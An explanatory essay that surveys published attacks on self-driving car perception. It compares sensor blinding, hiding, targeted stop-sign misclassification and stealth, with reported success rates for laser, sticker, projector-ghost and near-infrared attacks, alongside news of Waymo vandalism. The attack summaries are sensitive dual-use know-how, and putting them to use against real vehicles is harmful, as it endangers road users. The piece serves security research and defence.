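# Blocking a Sensor or Forcing a Chosen Error: Attack Goals in Machine Perception and the Role of Stealth

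## What an attack on machine perception can aim at

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to turn light, laser returns or radar returns into a description of the surroundings. Cars with driver assistance, driverless taxis, delivery robots and drones all depend on it. An attack on a perception system is a deliberate attempt to make that description empty, late or wrong. Researchers have built such attacks with stickers, projectors, lasers, radio transmitters and odd-shaped objects, mostly against road vehicles, and have tested most of them in simulation or on recorded data.

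An attacker can deprive the system of usable or timely input, which is called denial of service. An attacker can also make the system commit a specific error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, which is called targeted misclassification. Many published attacks fall between these extremes, and specialists disagree about which are most worrying.

### From the sign to the brakes

A car with one forward-facing camera approaches a stop sign. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of camera security by Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), divides the camera's work into four layers. In the physical world layer, daylight reflects off the sign. In the sensor layer, a lens focuses that light onto a chip, where each pixel records how much of it passed through a colour filter. Many of these chips read their pixels line by line, so a light that flickers fast enough can leave stripes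 across the picture. In the data preparation layer, an image signal processor, usually proprietary, reconstructs full colour, corrects tone and noise, and outputs a finished image. In the application layer, neural networks interpret the image. This layer also sends commands back to earlier layers, for instance to change the exposure.

Interpretation happens in several stages. A detector draws a box around each object and attaches a class label and a confidence score. Some systems locate and classify objects in one network. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) explains that others first find anything that resembles a traffic sign and then run a separate classifier on that patch of the image, which suits a task with many sign types. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so the system need not lose a sign because of one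 bad frame. Planning software works out where the car is, predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies, points out that each module treats the previous module's output as correct. An early error can therefore affect how the car steers and brakes.

An attacker can enter at any of these points, but the effort required varies widely. Someone at the roadside can alter the scene with a sticker or a projected image, or aim light, sound or electromagnetic interference at the sensor. Someone with access to the hardware can feed false image data into the link between camera and processor. Malware on the vehicle can alter frames before they reach the network, and someone who tampers with the training data can plant an error long before the car encounters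 the sign. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranks these positions by the access they require, with the roadside outsider needing the least.

Most of the research concerns attacks on sensor input. Khan and colleagues place 41 of their 48 studies in that category, seven under attacks on the processing algorithms and six under attacks on sensor fusion, with some studies counted more than once. Sensor fusion combines camera, lidar (laser ranging), radar or map data, and they regard it as a separate weak point. The input category is broad and includes interference with how a camera builds its image. Many cameras merge several exposures taken in quick succession, which works only if the light holds steady between them. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light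 to break that assumption, and the merged picture came out too dark or too bright before any neural network received it.

### One stop sign, five outcomes

Here x is the clean image of the sign, x′ is the image under attack, and f is the software that assigns a label, so f(x) = stop. Five things can go wrong.

- The camera delivers nothing usable. Strong light swamps the sensor, or the frames arrive too late to act on. This is denial of service, and its definition concerns the input alone: the attack has succeeded whatever the software then outputs.
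- The sign goes missing. The rest of the picture is fine, with lanes and cars in their places, but the detector returns no box for the sign. This is a hiding attack.
- The sign gets a wrong label, and any wrong label will do: f(x′) ≠ stop. Yield, no entry and speed limit 30 all count. This is untargeted misclassification.
- The sign becomes a speed limit of 50 because the attacker picked that label, t, beforehand: f(x′) = t. This is targeted misclassification.
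- A stop sign turns up in the output on a stretch of road that has none. This is an appearing attack, and the car may brake for it.

Attack goals can be ordered by how much the attacker controls what the system reports, from denial of service to targeted error. Blinding a camera forces no particular output, and hiding an object only requires that the system not report it. With N possible labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if the system outputs any of the N − 1 wrong ones, but a targeted attack needs the one the attacker chose. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, so the targeted success rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate on the same trials. Appearing attacks fit this order less neatly because they have no true label to replace, but their goal can also be loose (any phantom object) or exact (a phantom pedestrian in a particular lane).

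Neighbouring goals overlap. Blinding a camera completely also hides every sign in view, and glare that covers only one sign is hard to tell from a hiding attack. SlowTrack, an attack that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues summarise, adds fake object boxes until the perception software falls behind, so an appearing attack causes a denial of service. Forcing a chosen label can also stop traffic. For example, one targeted attack that Zimmer and colleagues mention makes the software classify every speed sign as a stop sign.

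Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to interfere with perception. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes earlier work on "semantic" denial of service, in which ordinary-looking road conditions make a cautious planner stop repeatedly, so the car makes no progress even though its camera works throughout.

The two ends of the range affected vehicles differently in one small experiment. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compared five kinds of attack on low-cost test vehicles. Denial of service lowered the frame rate and lengthened delays but disturbed the steering little. Projected false features and manipulated outputs caused large steering deviations with almost no computing overhead. The denial of service was a network attack, so its results are only a rough guide to the effects of dazzling a camera.

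### Where the taxonomies part ways

Published taxonomies agree fairly well on the goals in the middle of the range and poorly on those at the ends. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) lists four goals: hiding objects, adding objects, misclassifying them, and counterfeiting a signal such as GPS. Khan and colleagues define hiding, appearing, untargeted and targeted attacks much as above, and add a fifth goal, "move-in, move-out", in which the tracker's box slides off the real object, so that a car in the next lane seems to drift into the vehicle's own lane, or the car ahead seems to drift away. They treat denial of service as one of six classes of method, alongside signal spoofing and data poisoning, rather than as a goal, and say that it often leads to hiding, appearing or untargeted outcomes.

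| Outcome | Khan and colleagues | Modas and colleagues | Zimmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded camera | A method, with several possible outcomes | Hiding | Jamming, separate from their three attack types |
| Missing sign | Hiding | Hiding | Hiding, a service disruption |
| Any wrong label | Non-target attack | Misclassifying | "Weak" untargeted attack, a service disruption |
| Chosen wrong label | Target attack | Misclassifying | Targeted attack |
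| Sign from nowhere | Appearing or creating | Adding | No category |

There is good reason to keep denial of service as a separate attack goal, because a blinded camera gives the rest of the vehicle evidence that a hidden sign does not. Software can raise an alarm over a black frame, but a normal-looking frame with one sign missing offers no such clue. Sorting attacks only by the detector's output is reasonable for someone who builds detectors, but it loses this difference, since both attacks end with no box where one should be. Kühr and colleagues come closer to keeping the goals separate when they write that blinding typically ends in denial of service for the whole system.

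Modas and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as a change g to a signal x that alters the output, f(g(x)) ≠ f(x), while keeping the distortion between g(x) and x below a limit ε. They say this limit ensures that the attack does not destroy the information in the signal. Blinding a camera violates this condition, yet their survey still classifies blinding as hiding.

Computer security has older terms for these goals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists three kinds of violation that specialists already recognised: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of use. Its examples of denial of use include firing a bullet into a computer. Engineers now say that modification harms integrity and denial of use harms availability. On the face of it, the stop sign misread as a speed limit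 sign is an integrity failure, and the dazzled camera is an availability failure.

Machine-learning researchers have found the distinction between integrity and availability awkward to apply to their field. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) counts an attack as an availability violation if it causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that normal operation breaks down. By that standard, enough wrong labels would qualify even if the camera were working perfectly. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) partly explains the difficulty by saying that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and makes sense only for the whole system. A classifier always returns an output, but the car that relies on it can still lose service.

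The current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, March 2025) gives attackers three objectives. An availability breakdown disrupts "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, an integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the adversary, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. Making a system misread a stop sign as a speed limit, one of the report's examples, is an integrity violation. Untargeted errors also fall under integrity, because the taxonomy treats both targeted and untargeted errors as evasion, meaning attacks that alter the input to a finished model. Dazzling a camera with a lamp fits the definition of an availability breakdown but none of the three routes to one that NIST names, which are poisoned training data, poisoned model parameters, and queries that use up energy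 or time.

The word "targeted" has several meanings. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) uses it for an attack on a few particular samples, such as one spam email, whatever errors result. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish three targets that the word tends to merge: a particular object, a particular error (a speed limit of 60 read as 90) and a particular failure of the vehicle (a sudden stop). Targeted misclassification concerns the particular error, so an attacker can fully achieve it without knowing how the car will respond.

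### What the attacker has to know

NIST sorts attackers by knowledge as well as by aim. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has some knowledge in between. Few real attackers will have a carmaker's model files, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how badly a system can fail against the strongest attacker.

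An attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes to the image of a stop sign push the output towards "speed limit 50". Without the model, the attacker must try changes and see how the scores change, or work out the changes on a stand-in model and hope that they carry over to the real one. Zimmer and colleagues' targeted attack is black-box, so a chosen error does not strictly require the model's internals. But the attack does require the classifier's output probabilities for inputs the attacker chooses, and a carmaker has no obvious reason to provide those.

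Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues analysed 21 attacks that each led to some failure of a whole vehicle or drone. Only four worked without inside knowledge of the perception model, but nearly all worked without inside knowledge of the wider system. They argue that using a chosen error to cause a chosen vehicle failure takes deeper knowledge of the system than attackers usually have, so many researchers cause an arbitrary error and then see what happens.

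Blocking a sensor places different demands on the attacker. Domeke and colleagues assumed no access to the camera, its merging algorithm or any downstream model. Their attacker needed a line of sight, enough light, and pulses that fell unevenly across the exposures. These requirements are physical and don't involve stolen files, though distance or daylight can make the attack fail.

### What a success rate counts

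Almost every paper in this field reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the stated goal. Modas and colleagues define it as the percentage of adversarial examples that mislead the system. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one example, which might be a single frame, a whole drive past the sign, or an occasion when the car did something wrong.

The choice can change the number enormously. On one home security camera, Domeke and colleagues found that pulsed light made 33.7% of frames extremely dark. On the same camera the built-in low-visibility response came on in 10 of 10 trials, and in none of the 10 under steady light or under random flashing. So the same device yields about a third or a clean sweep, depending on the unit. (Ten trials is also not many. An attack that worked only 74% of the time would still manage ten out of ten about once in twenty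 attempts.)

An attack with a high per-frame success rate can also have little effect. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign for four seconds while its camera records 30 frames a second, or 120 frames in all. An attack makes the detector miss the sign in 30% of those frames, chosen at random. If the tracker forgets a sign only after ten misses in a row, the chance that this happens during the approach is roughly one in two thousand. If the same 36 misses come back to back, the success rate is still 30%, but the tracker forgets the sign after the tenth miss and goes without it for most of a second.

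The vehicle's action is the hardest outcome to measure and the one a defender cares about. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that reported wrong predictions but no vehicle behaviour, one of several filters that cut 50 candidate papers to 21. Khan and colleagues found that only 15 of their 48 studies included any real-world testing. A headline success rate of 90% or more therefore usually measures success on images, not whether a car would have run the sign.

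Stealth is the degree to which an attack escapes notice, and it applies to all five outcomes. It must be judged relative to a specific observer, such as a person on the pavement, monitoring software in the car, or an investigator the next day. Light just outside the visible range may be invisible to a pedestrian but obvious in the camera's data. Specialists disagree about which goal defenders should fear most and how far an attacker must hide. Some put blocking first because they consider it easier and think the attacker may not need to hide at all. Others put the chosen error first because a vehicle may act on a confident wrong answer. Still others start from concealment, arguing that the need to stay unnoticed determines which attacks are possible.

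## The case that blocking the view is the likelier attack

The argument that blocking is likelier starts from how easy it is. Putting a bag over a stop sign takes far less skill and time than calculating a pattern that makes a network read the sign as a speed limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton, gives the fullest version of the argument. It criticises the approach of well over fifty papers that had proposed defences against tiny changes to an image, many of them in the name of security. In those papers the attacker receives a random image, may alter it only slightly, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers have to work under those rules.

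### Five sets of options

They sort attackers by what they can get away with presenting to the system.

| Attacker's options | Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Nobody may be able to tell the altered input from the original, which the attacker did not choose | None found |
| Content-preserving change | The change can be obvious, but the original content must survive | A pirate crops or re-films a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
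| Non-suspicious input | Anything goes if it looks real to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that guards take for an ordinary face |
| Content-constrained input | Anything goes if it carries the payload | A spammer rewrites an email at will but keeps the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | None | A thief shows a stolen phone whatever will unlock it |

Most of these sets fit inside one another. An indistinguishable change to a stop sign also preserves its content, and the unconstrained set contains every input. The best attack in a larger set succeeds at least as often as the best attack in a smaller set inside it, because the attacker can still use every option in the smaller set. A defence that holds only against the smallest set may therefore fail against the others. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier with the strongest known defence against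 small pixel changes. Altering only the background, which left the digit readable, beat the defence every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries before the classifier made a mistake.

They then looked for a real product, service or system where the attacker strictly needed an indistinguishable change, and found none. In many of their examples, being harder to spot would help the attacker but wasn't necessary for success. Because this conclusion rests on a failed search, and they call their scenarios sketches, one good counterexample would overturn it. Concealment can still matter, as it does for the banned visitor who has to fool the guards, but a stop sign usually has no guard.

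### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on attacks that use tiny changes often take an altered stop sign as their motivating example. Suppose the attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction. A subtle pattern takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the software in those cars. Gilmer and colleagues list easier ways to cause crashes there: pasting a picture of another sign over most of the stop sign, putting a bag over it, or knocking it down.

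Knocking down a road sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, and one estimate puts its success at "tricking" the model at 100%. A subtle pattern has to keep working as the light, the car's angle to the sign and the sign's size in the image change. Knocking the sign down is effective regardless of these conditions. Signs also already get knocked down without anyone trying to attack an AI system.

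Designers have to make the car safe at a junction where it sees no stop sign, even if no one ever attacks it, because signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some signs in plain view. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is worth having if it resists imperceptible tampering better but reads ordinary signs worse.

The 100% figure counts signs the software fails to report, not crashes. Taking down a stop sign is also hard to call an attack on perception, because the camera has a clear view, the software correctly reports no sign there, and a human driver who doesn't know the junction is fooled too. Covering the sign with a bag is closer to a hiding attack. Neither is strictly denial of service, since the sensor's input is fine. Pasting a different sign over the stop sign forces a chosen error.

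The stop-sign argument mainly supports the claim that attackers will be crude. It supports blocking only to the extent that crude methods remove information rather than replace it, which they mostly do, because there are many more ways to spoil a view than to produce one particular false one. Another example from Gilmer and colleagues supports blocking more directly. A driver who wants to dodge traffic-camera fines could in principle design a number plate that the software misreads, but a misreading guarantees that a person will review the photograph. They expect the driver to prefer fake mud or a clear spray meant to overexpose the plate in the photograph, because either would also defeat the human reviewer.

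### What an attack costs

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) write in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field, that researchers often get the economics of these attacks wrong, because it is unclear that an attacker would choose a calculated pattern over other methods, including ones that involve no machine learning. Their example is again the stop sign, which is easier to obscure or remove than to doctor. They add that a model cannot tell a large change from a small one, so keeping the change small helps only if a person is watching, and in most cases nobody supervises the model. The survey relies heavily on Gilmer and colleagues, however, so it is not independent support for their argument.

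Better support comes from Ivan Evtimov, who had reason to disagree because he helped develop the stop-sign sticker attack that Gilmer and colleagues had singled out as laborious. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) concluded from probing deployed machine-learning software with millions of users that unsophisticated attacks are "currently more probable and just as hard to defend against". They borrow Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of a work factor, which holds that a defender should make an attack take more effort or money than it is worth to the attacker. By that measure, sophisticated attacks are less attractive. Adversarial patches require knowledge of machine learning and of the model's internals, and projected images need particular conditions or expensive equipment. Even when attackers knew every parameter, they seldom succeeded at the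 first attempt, and on video a physical pattern would work in some frames and fail in others. These conclusions are a judgement from experience with software, not a count of attacks on cars.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers take the cheaper route to their goal. (An attacker can use a model's gradient to find small changes that push the model towards an error.) They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which a security company's deep-learning detector had been unsure. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In the few they examined closely, the attackers had used tricks that are decades old. Of 88 papers on attacking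 machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, most of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. Academics staged some of these without malice, and ordinary security measures outside machine learning could largely have prevented others. Outside vision, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated in May 2026 that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

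The lack of reported subtle attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a subtle attack that worked on a car would look like a software fault, and nobody would report it as an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Cones, eggs and bare hands

People attack driverless cars, and the cases that reach the news are crude. *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (Silicon Valley Daily, 2025) cites court documents alleging that a man in San Francisco dived onto the bonnet of a Waymo robotaxi in July 2025 and put a traffic cone over its sensor dome, then damaged the top sensor of another Waymo later that month. A year afterwards, police in Los Angeles arrested a man whom bystanders had filmed on the roof of a Waymo, pulling pieces off its lidar (*Shirtless man arrested after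 police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

In Denver, police believe one man has boxed in Waymo robotaxis with his car and traffic cones and thrown eggs at them at least 30 times since September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo had to take the cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 to clean them. The cars' cameras recorded him, but prosecutors had not charged him by early December.

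These cases fit the view, with two reservations. Bystanders film the crude attacks, so the news will always contain more of them than of subtle ones. Also, most of the attackers weren't trying to defeat perception. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, explains that protesters in San Francisco put a cone on the bonnet because the software treats it as a construction hazard that the car cannot pass. The car detects the cone and stops as designed, so it provides no service even though no sensor has failed. This is the semantic denial of service described earlier. Only the cone over the dome and the broken lidar deprive the car of input.

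### Blinding and jamming in the laboratory

In 2015, *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, reported the classic tests of attacks on the sensors themselves. The researchers attacked a commercial driver-assistance camera and a lidar with commodity hardware costing under $60 and no inside knowledge of either device.

A camera compensates for bright light by reducing its exposure and gain. Once both are at their minimum, more light washes out the picture. Petit and colleagues measured this effect by correlating the distribution of brightness in the image with the light off and on, where 1 means no change. A visible laser lowered the correlation to about 0.15. The effect of near-infrared lamps, which a bystander would not see, depended on the light in the room. In the dark, one array of them pushed the correlation below 0.1 at distances of one to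 two metres, lower than the laser did. In a room lit to 250 lux, the near-infrared lamps left it mostly above 0.95, and outdoor daylight is far brighter than that. Even in the dark, they did not blind the camera completely. The abstract of *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (Stottelaar, 2015), the thesis behind the work, also reports that the near-infrared sources could not blind the camera but that a cheap, low-power visible laser could.

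Sudden light was more effective than steady light. In a separate test, against a dark backdrop that kept the camera sensitive, near-infrared lamps obscured most of the image for several seconds. In the run that Petit and colleagues describe in detail, the image recovered 0.3 seconds after the lamp went off. They also played dashcam footage in front of the camera and fed it a simulated speed of 130 km/h. With the laser on, the camera's display went blank and the camera no longer detected the vehicle ahead.

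The lidar results support this view less than people sometimes assume. Petit and colleagues state that jamming worked, but the experiments they present in detail produced false echoes and phantom walls, which are appearing attacks. They do explain why jamming should be easier. A jammer only has to send light at the lidar, while an attacker placing a phantom object must also catch the lidar's pulses and reply within about 1.3 microseconds. The gaps between pulses widen with distance, so a small receiver far away will probably miss them.

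Petit and colleagues ran all of these tests indoors on stationary equipment, with the camera no more than two metres from the lights. The sensors are now more than a decade old. The researchers expected similar results outdoors but had not yet tested there.

### Replies

Aiming is the most practical difficulty. The laser that worked best had a beam narrower than the camera's lens, and the attacker would have to keep it on that lens while the car moved. Petit and colleagues call this very challenging for a person and suggest automatic tracking, which would require more skill and equipment. Blocking the view takes little of either when the attacker tampers with the scene, such as by putting a bag over a stop sign, or with a car that has stopped, but dazzling a car at speed loses that advantage.

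Gilmer and colleagues grant that concealment has value too, since a less obvious attack gives the attacker deniability and may go undetected for longer. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes patterns that look like advertising logos or street art but that the software recognizes as a traffic sign. According to its threat model, such a pattern breaks no traffic rule, arouses little suspicion and can go on a T-shirt or the back of a van. It is much less conspicuous than the man on the Waymo's roof. But the Denver case suggests that a conspicuous attacker can also carry on for months. The attack on sign recognition also assumes full knowledge of the target model, though its designers expect to relax that assumption by using patterns that carry over between models. How much longer a concealed attack lasts depends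 on how quickly someone would have removed a visible one.

A stronger objection is that if every car must cope with missing signs, then cars are already built to survive a blocked sign, while nobody may have planned for a car that confidently reads a false speed limit. This has some merit, but false signs are not wholly unforeseen. Gilmer and colleagues list pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs among the things a self-driving car must handle, and note that many shops sell such shirts. The objection also doesn't refute the claim that blocking is the likelier attack, since the most common attack can still do little harm. The stop-sign argument is almost entirely about likelihood, and how much harm blocking does depends on how cars respond when input disappears, which is an empirical question.

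If blocking is the likelier attack, attacks on deployed vehicles should keep looking like the ones in San Francisco and Los Angeles: visible, cheap, made without any knowledge of the model, and more often meant to cover or break something than to cause a particular false reading. A single confirmed case of a pattern calculated against a carmaker's network would be a surprise, and a run of them would refute the claim. Gilmer and colleagues argue that withstanding a simple attacker is a necessary step towards withstanding a sophisticated one with the same options. Defenders should therefore make a vehicle safe with a covered lens, a dead lidar or a missing sign before they spend money on protecting it from subtle patterns, which would be the rarer attack.

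## The case that a chosen wrong answer is the graver attack

A rare attack can still deserve the most attention if it does more damage when it works. Zimmer and colleagues take this view of targeted misclassification. They write that reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 50 is a greater safety hazard than "a simple service disruption", which they say is what hiding attacks and untargeted errors usually cause. A targeted attack lets the adversary aim for specific damage, such as making a car speed up where it should stop.

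This holds only if the vehicle acts on the false reading, nothing on board flags a fault, and the attacker can pick a reading that leads to the intended harm.

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows how a perception error can reach the driving decision. An attacker covers their own car with a fixed pattern, which shifts the three-dimensional box that another car's software draws around it. The other car then tracks, predicts and plans from the shifted box, though the attacker never touches its software. The attacker may want to cause dangerous driving or just to gain an advantage on the road. Dazzling the other car's camera would be a poor way to gain an advantage, because the attacker could not tell what the car would do next.

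In the small experiment on low-cost test vehicles in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a monitor that watches frame timing would have caught the denial of service but missed the tampering with the network's output, which left the frame rate normal. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) make a similar point about cameras in *GhostImage*. They say earlier remote attacks on cameras amounted to denial of service, which defenders can easily detect and can offset with sensor fusion.

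### Any error or one particular error

Let f_i(x) be the score that a classifier gives to label i for image x. The classifier outputs whichever label scores highest. The true label is s, the attacker's choice is t, and x′ is the image under attack. Zimmer and colleagues express each goal as a quantity that the attacker must push below zero:

- Untargeted: U(x′) = f_s(x′) − max_{i≠s} f_i(x′)
- Targeted: T(x′) = max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′)

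U is the lead of the true label s over the highest-scoring wrong label, and T is the amount by which the chosen label t trails the highest-scoring other label. The highest-scoring wrong label scores at least as high as t, so U ≤ f_s − f_t. The highest-scoring label other than t scores at least as high as s, so f_s − f_t ≤ T. Together these give U ≤ T for every image, which formalizes the earlier point that every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Forcing the chosen label therefore takes at least as large a change as forcing some error. The smallest changes needed are equal only if the attacker wants the label that is easiest to reach.

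A linear classifier shows how far apart they can be. It scores each label as f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i, where w_i is a list of weights, one per pixel value. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive the smallest change that lets label i catch up with the true label:

(f_s(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖w_s − w_i‖

This is the score lead divided by the length of the weight difference. A change r alters the lead by (w_s − w_i)·r, so a change of a given length has the most effect when it points along the weight difference.

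Suppose "stop" outscores "yield" by 1 and "speed limit" by 4, the weight difference has length 2 in both cases, and no other label is closer than "yield". The smallest change that produces any error is 1/2 = 0.5. Forcing "speed limit" takes a change of at least 4/2 = 2.0, four times as large. A change of 2.0 is enough if the directions that favour "yield" and "speed limit" are at right angles. If they are only 60 degrees apart, pushing towards "speed limit" also raises the score for "yield", which "speed limit" must overtake too, so the attacker needs about 2.08.

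Neural networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeats this calculation on a linear approximation around the current image until the label flips. It may miss the smallest change that works, but it nearly always finds a tiny one that produces some wrong label. For one network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, the average change was about 0.2% of the image's length, with both treated as vectors of pixel values.

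The wrong label that takes the smallest change to produce may also do little harm. A car that classifies a stop sign as a yield sign should still slow down, so an attacker who wants it to continue at full speed has to make a larger change.

### From dazzle to a chosen label

In 2015, Petit and colleagues tested attacks meant to take information away from a camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, forced a specific false reading by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers resembled graffiti, which most people ignore. The researchers had trained the classifier, knew all its parameters, and picked "Speed Limit 45" as the false label. The classifier gave that label at all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera,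 and the classifier gave the label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier labelled the stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary tests.

The first classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, "Speed Limit 45", ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, so software that discards low-confidence readings would have rejected some of them. The second classifier's confidence was usually above 0.85.

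The researchers had also cropped each picture by hand to match the framing they had designed for. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the first classifier gave the chosen label 70% of the time and some wrong label 90% of the time, while the second did so 60% and 100% of the time. Each pair of rates comes from the same test, so the difference shows how much the success rate falls when the attack must produce one particular label. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a separate group showed that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time.

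GhostImage moved the attack from the sign to the camera. When bright light enters a lens, some of it bounces between the glass surfaces and leaves faint patches called ghosts elsewhere in the picture. Man and colleagues found that a projector can put a pattern in these patches, so an attacker off to one side could cover a sign in the image without standing in front of it. The camera's automatic exposure helps the attacker by darkening the rest of the scene in response to the light. The researchers tested two goals, creating a sign that was not there and changing a real sign into another of the attacker's choice.

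An attacker who knew the camera but not the classifier did poorly. At one metre the attack created the chosen sign 41% of the time and altered a real sign 33% of the time, and at five metres the rates fell to 10% and 0%. Knowing the classifier's parameters raised the success rate to as much as 100% at short range.

A ghost holds fewer blocks of colour the further away the projector is. In emulated tests on a classifier with 1,000 labels, a pattern of three by three blocks always produced some wrong label. Attempts to force a chosen label succeeded close to 100% of the time with 15 by 15 blocks, but success dropped sharply at 10 by 10 and below because a coarse pattern gives the attacker too few choices to specify a result.

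Outdoors, with the projector about four metres from a camera on a car, the attack failed completely at noon (40,000 lux). It altered signs as intended 51% of the time at dusk (4,000 lux) and 42.9% at night (30 lux). Some pairs of signs were much easier than average, and the classifier labelled the stop sign "yield" in every trial at dusk and at night. Man and colleagues concede that the ghost must cover the sign almost exactly, so an attacker who could not track a moving camera would succeed only sporadically.

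### A chosen label in invisible light

Other researchers had already attacked sign recognition with near-infrared light. According to Zimmer and colleagues, those attacks could lower a classifier's confidence in the right answer but offered too little control to select a wrong one. Their method shines infrared light onto the sign through a patterned film. The camera records a colour shift, mostly towards red, where the light lands, and the sign looks normal where the film blocks it. People cannot see the resulting pattern, and the attacker can adjust it in enough ways to steer the classifier towards a chosen label.

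They first simulated this on images of German and American signs, with three targeted goals: lowering a speed limit to the lowest value, raising it to the highest, and turning a stop sign into a given speed limit. The stop sign was the hardest to change, probably because it looks unlike a speed limit sign. The table shows their simulated results on German signs under different levels of ambient light.

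| Light on the sign | Stop sign read as the chosen speed limit | Any sign read as any other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 lux | 73.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 67.9% |

Ambient light weakens both attacks, but the targeted one collapses first. The columns are only a rough measure of how much harder it is to force a chosen error, because the targeted test used only speed limits, which resemble one another, while the untargeted test used all 43 types of sign. At 10 lux, raising a speed limit to the highest value worked 99.9% of the time, more often than the untargeted attack. This is consistent with U ≤ T, which applies only when both attacks are tested on the same images.

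The physical tests used real signs in about 1,000 lux of light, with ten patterns for each goal. Indoors, every pattern worked. Outdoors, nine of ten made the speed limit read as lower, as intended, eight of ten made it read as higher, and all ten made the stop sign read as the chosen speed limit. Zimmer and colleagues then drove past the signs with a camera mounted at the rear-view mirror.

| Goal | Frames at 10 km/h | Frames at 30 km/h |
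|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limit | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Raise the speed limit | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Turn stop into a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

These are strong results, though for safety the researchers did not test higher speeds. The light levels were also low for the outdoors. The infrared lamp gave a clear pattern up to about 1,100 lux, roughly a quarter of what Man and colleagues measured at dusk. The attack suits night, deep shade and indoor car parks, and car headlights did not noticeably weaken it.

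It also rests on three assumptions about the victim. One is that the camera lacks an infrared filter, which Zimmer and colleagues consider common because filters add cost and weaken night vision. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter against a different infrared attack, which uses a spinning display mounted in front of the sign. The attack fooled two classifiers in every image without the filter, but with the filter both classified every image correctly. A filter therefore stops this kind of attack where a carmaker can accept weaker night vision.

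The attack also requires the vehicle to rely on vision alone. Zimmer and colleagues reply that maps are often missing or out of date, and that a car that detects a limit of 20 where its map gives 80 will probably brake anyway. This holds for a false low limit, but if a sign appears to allow 80 where the map gives 20, a cautious car could keep to 20 and the attacker would gain nothing.

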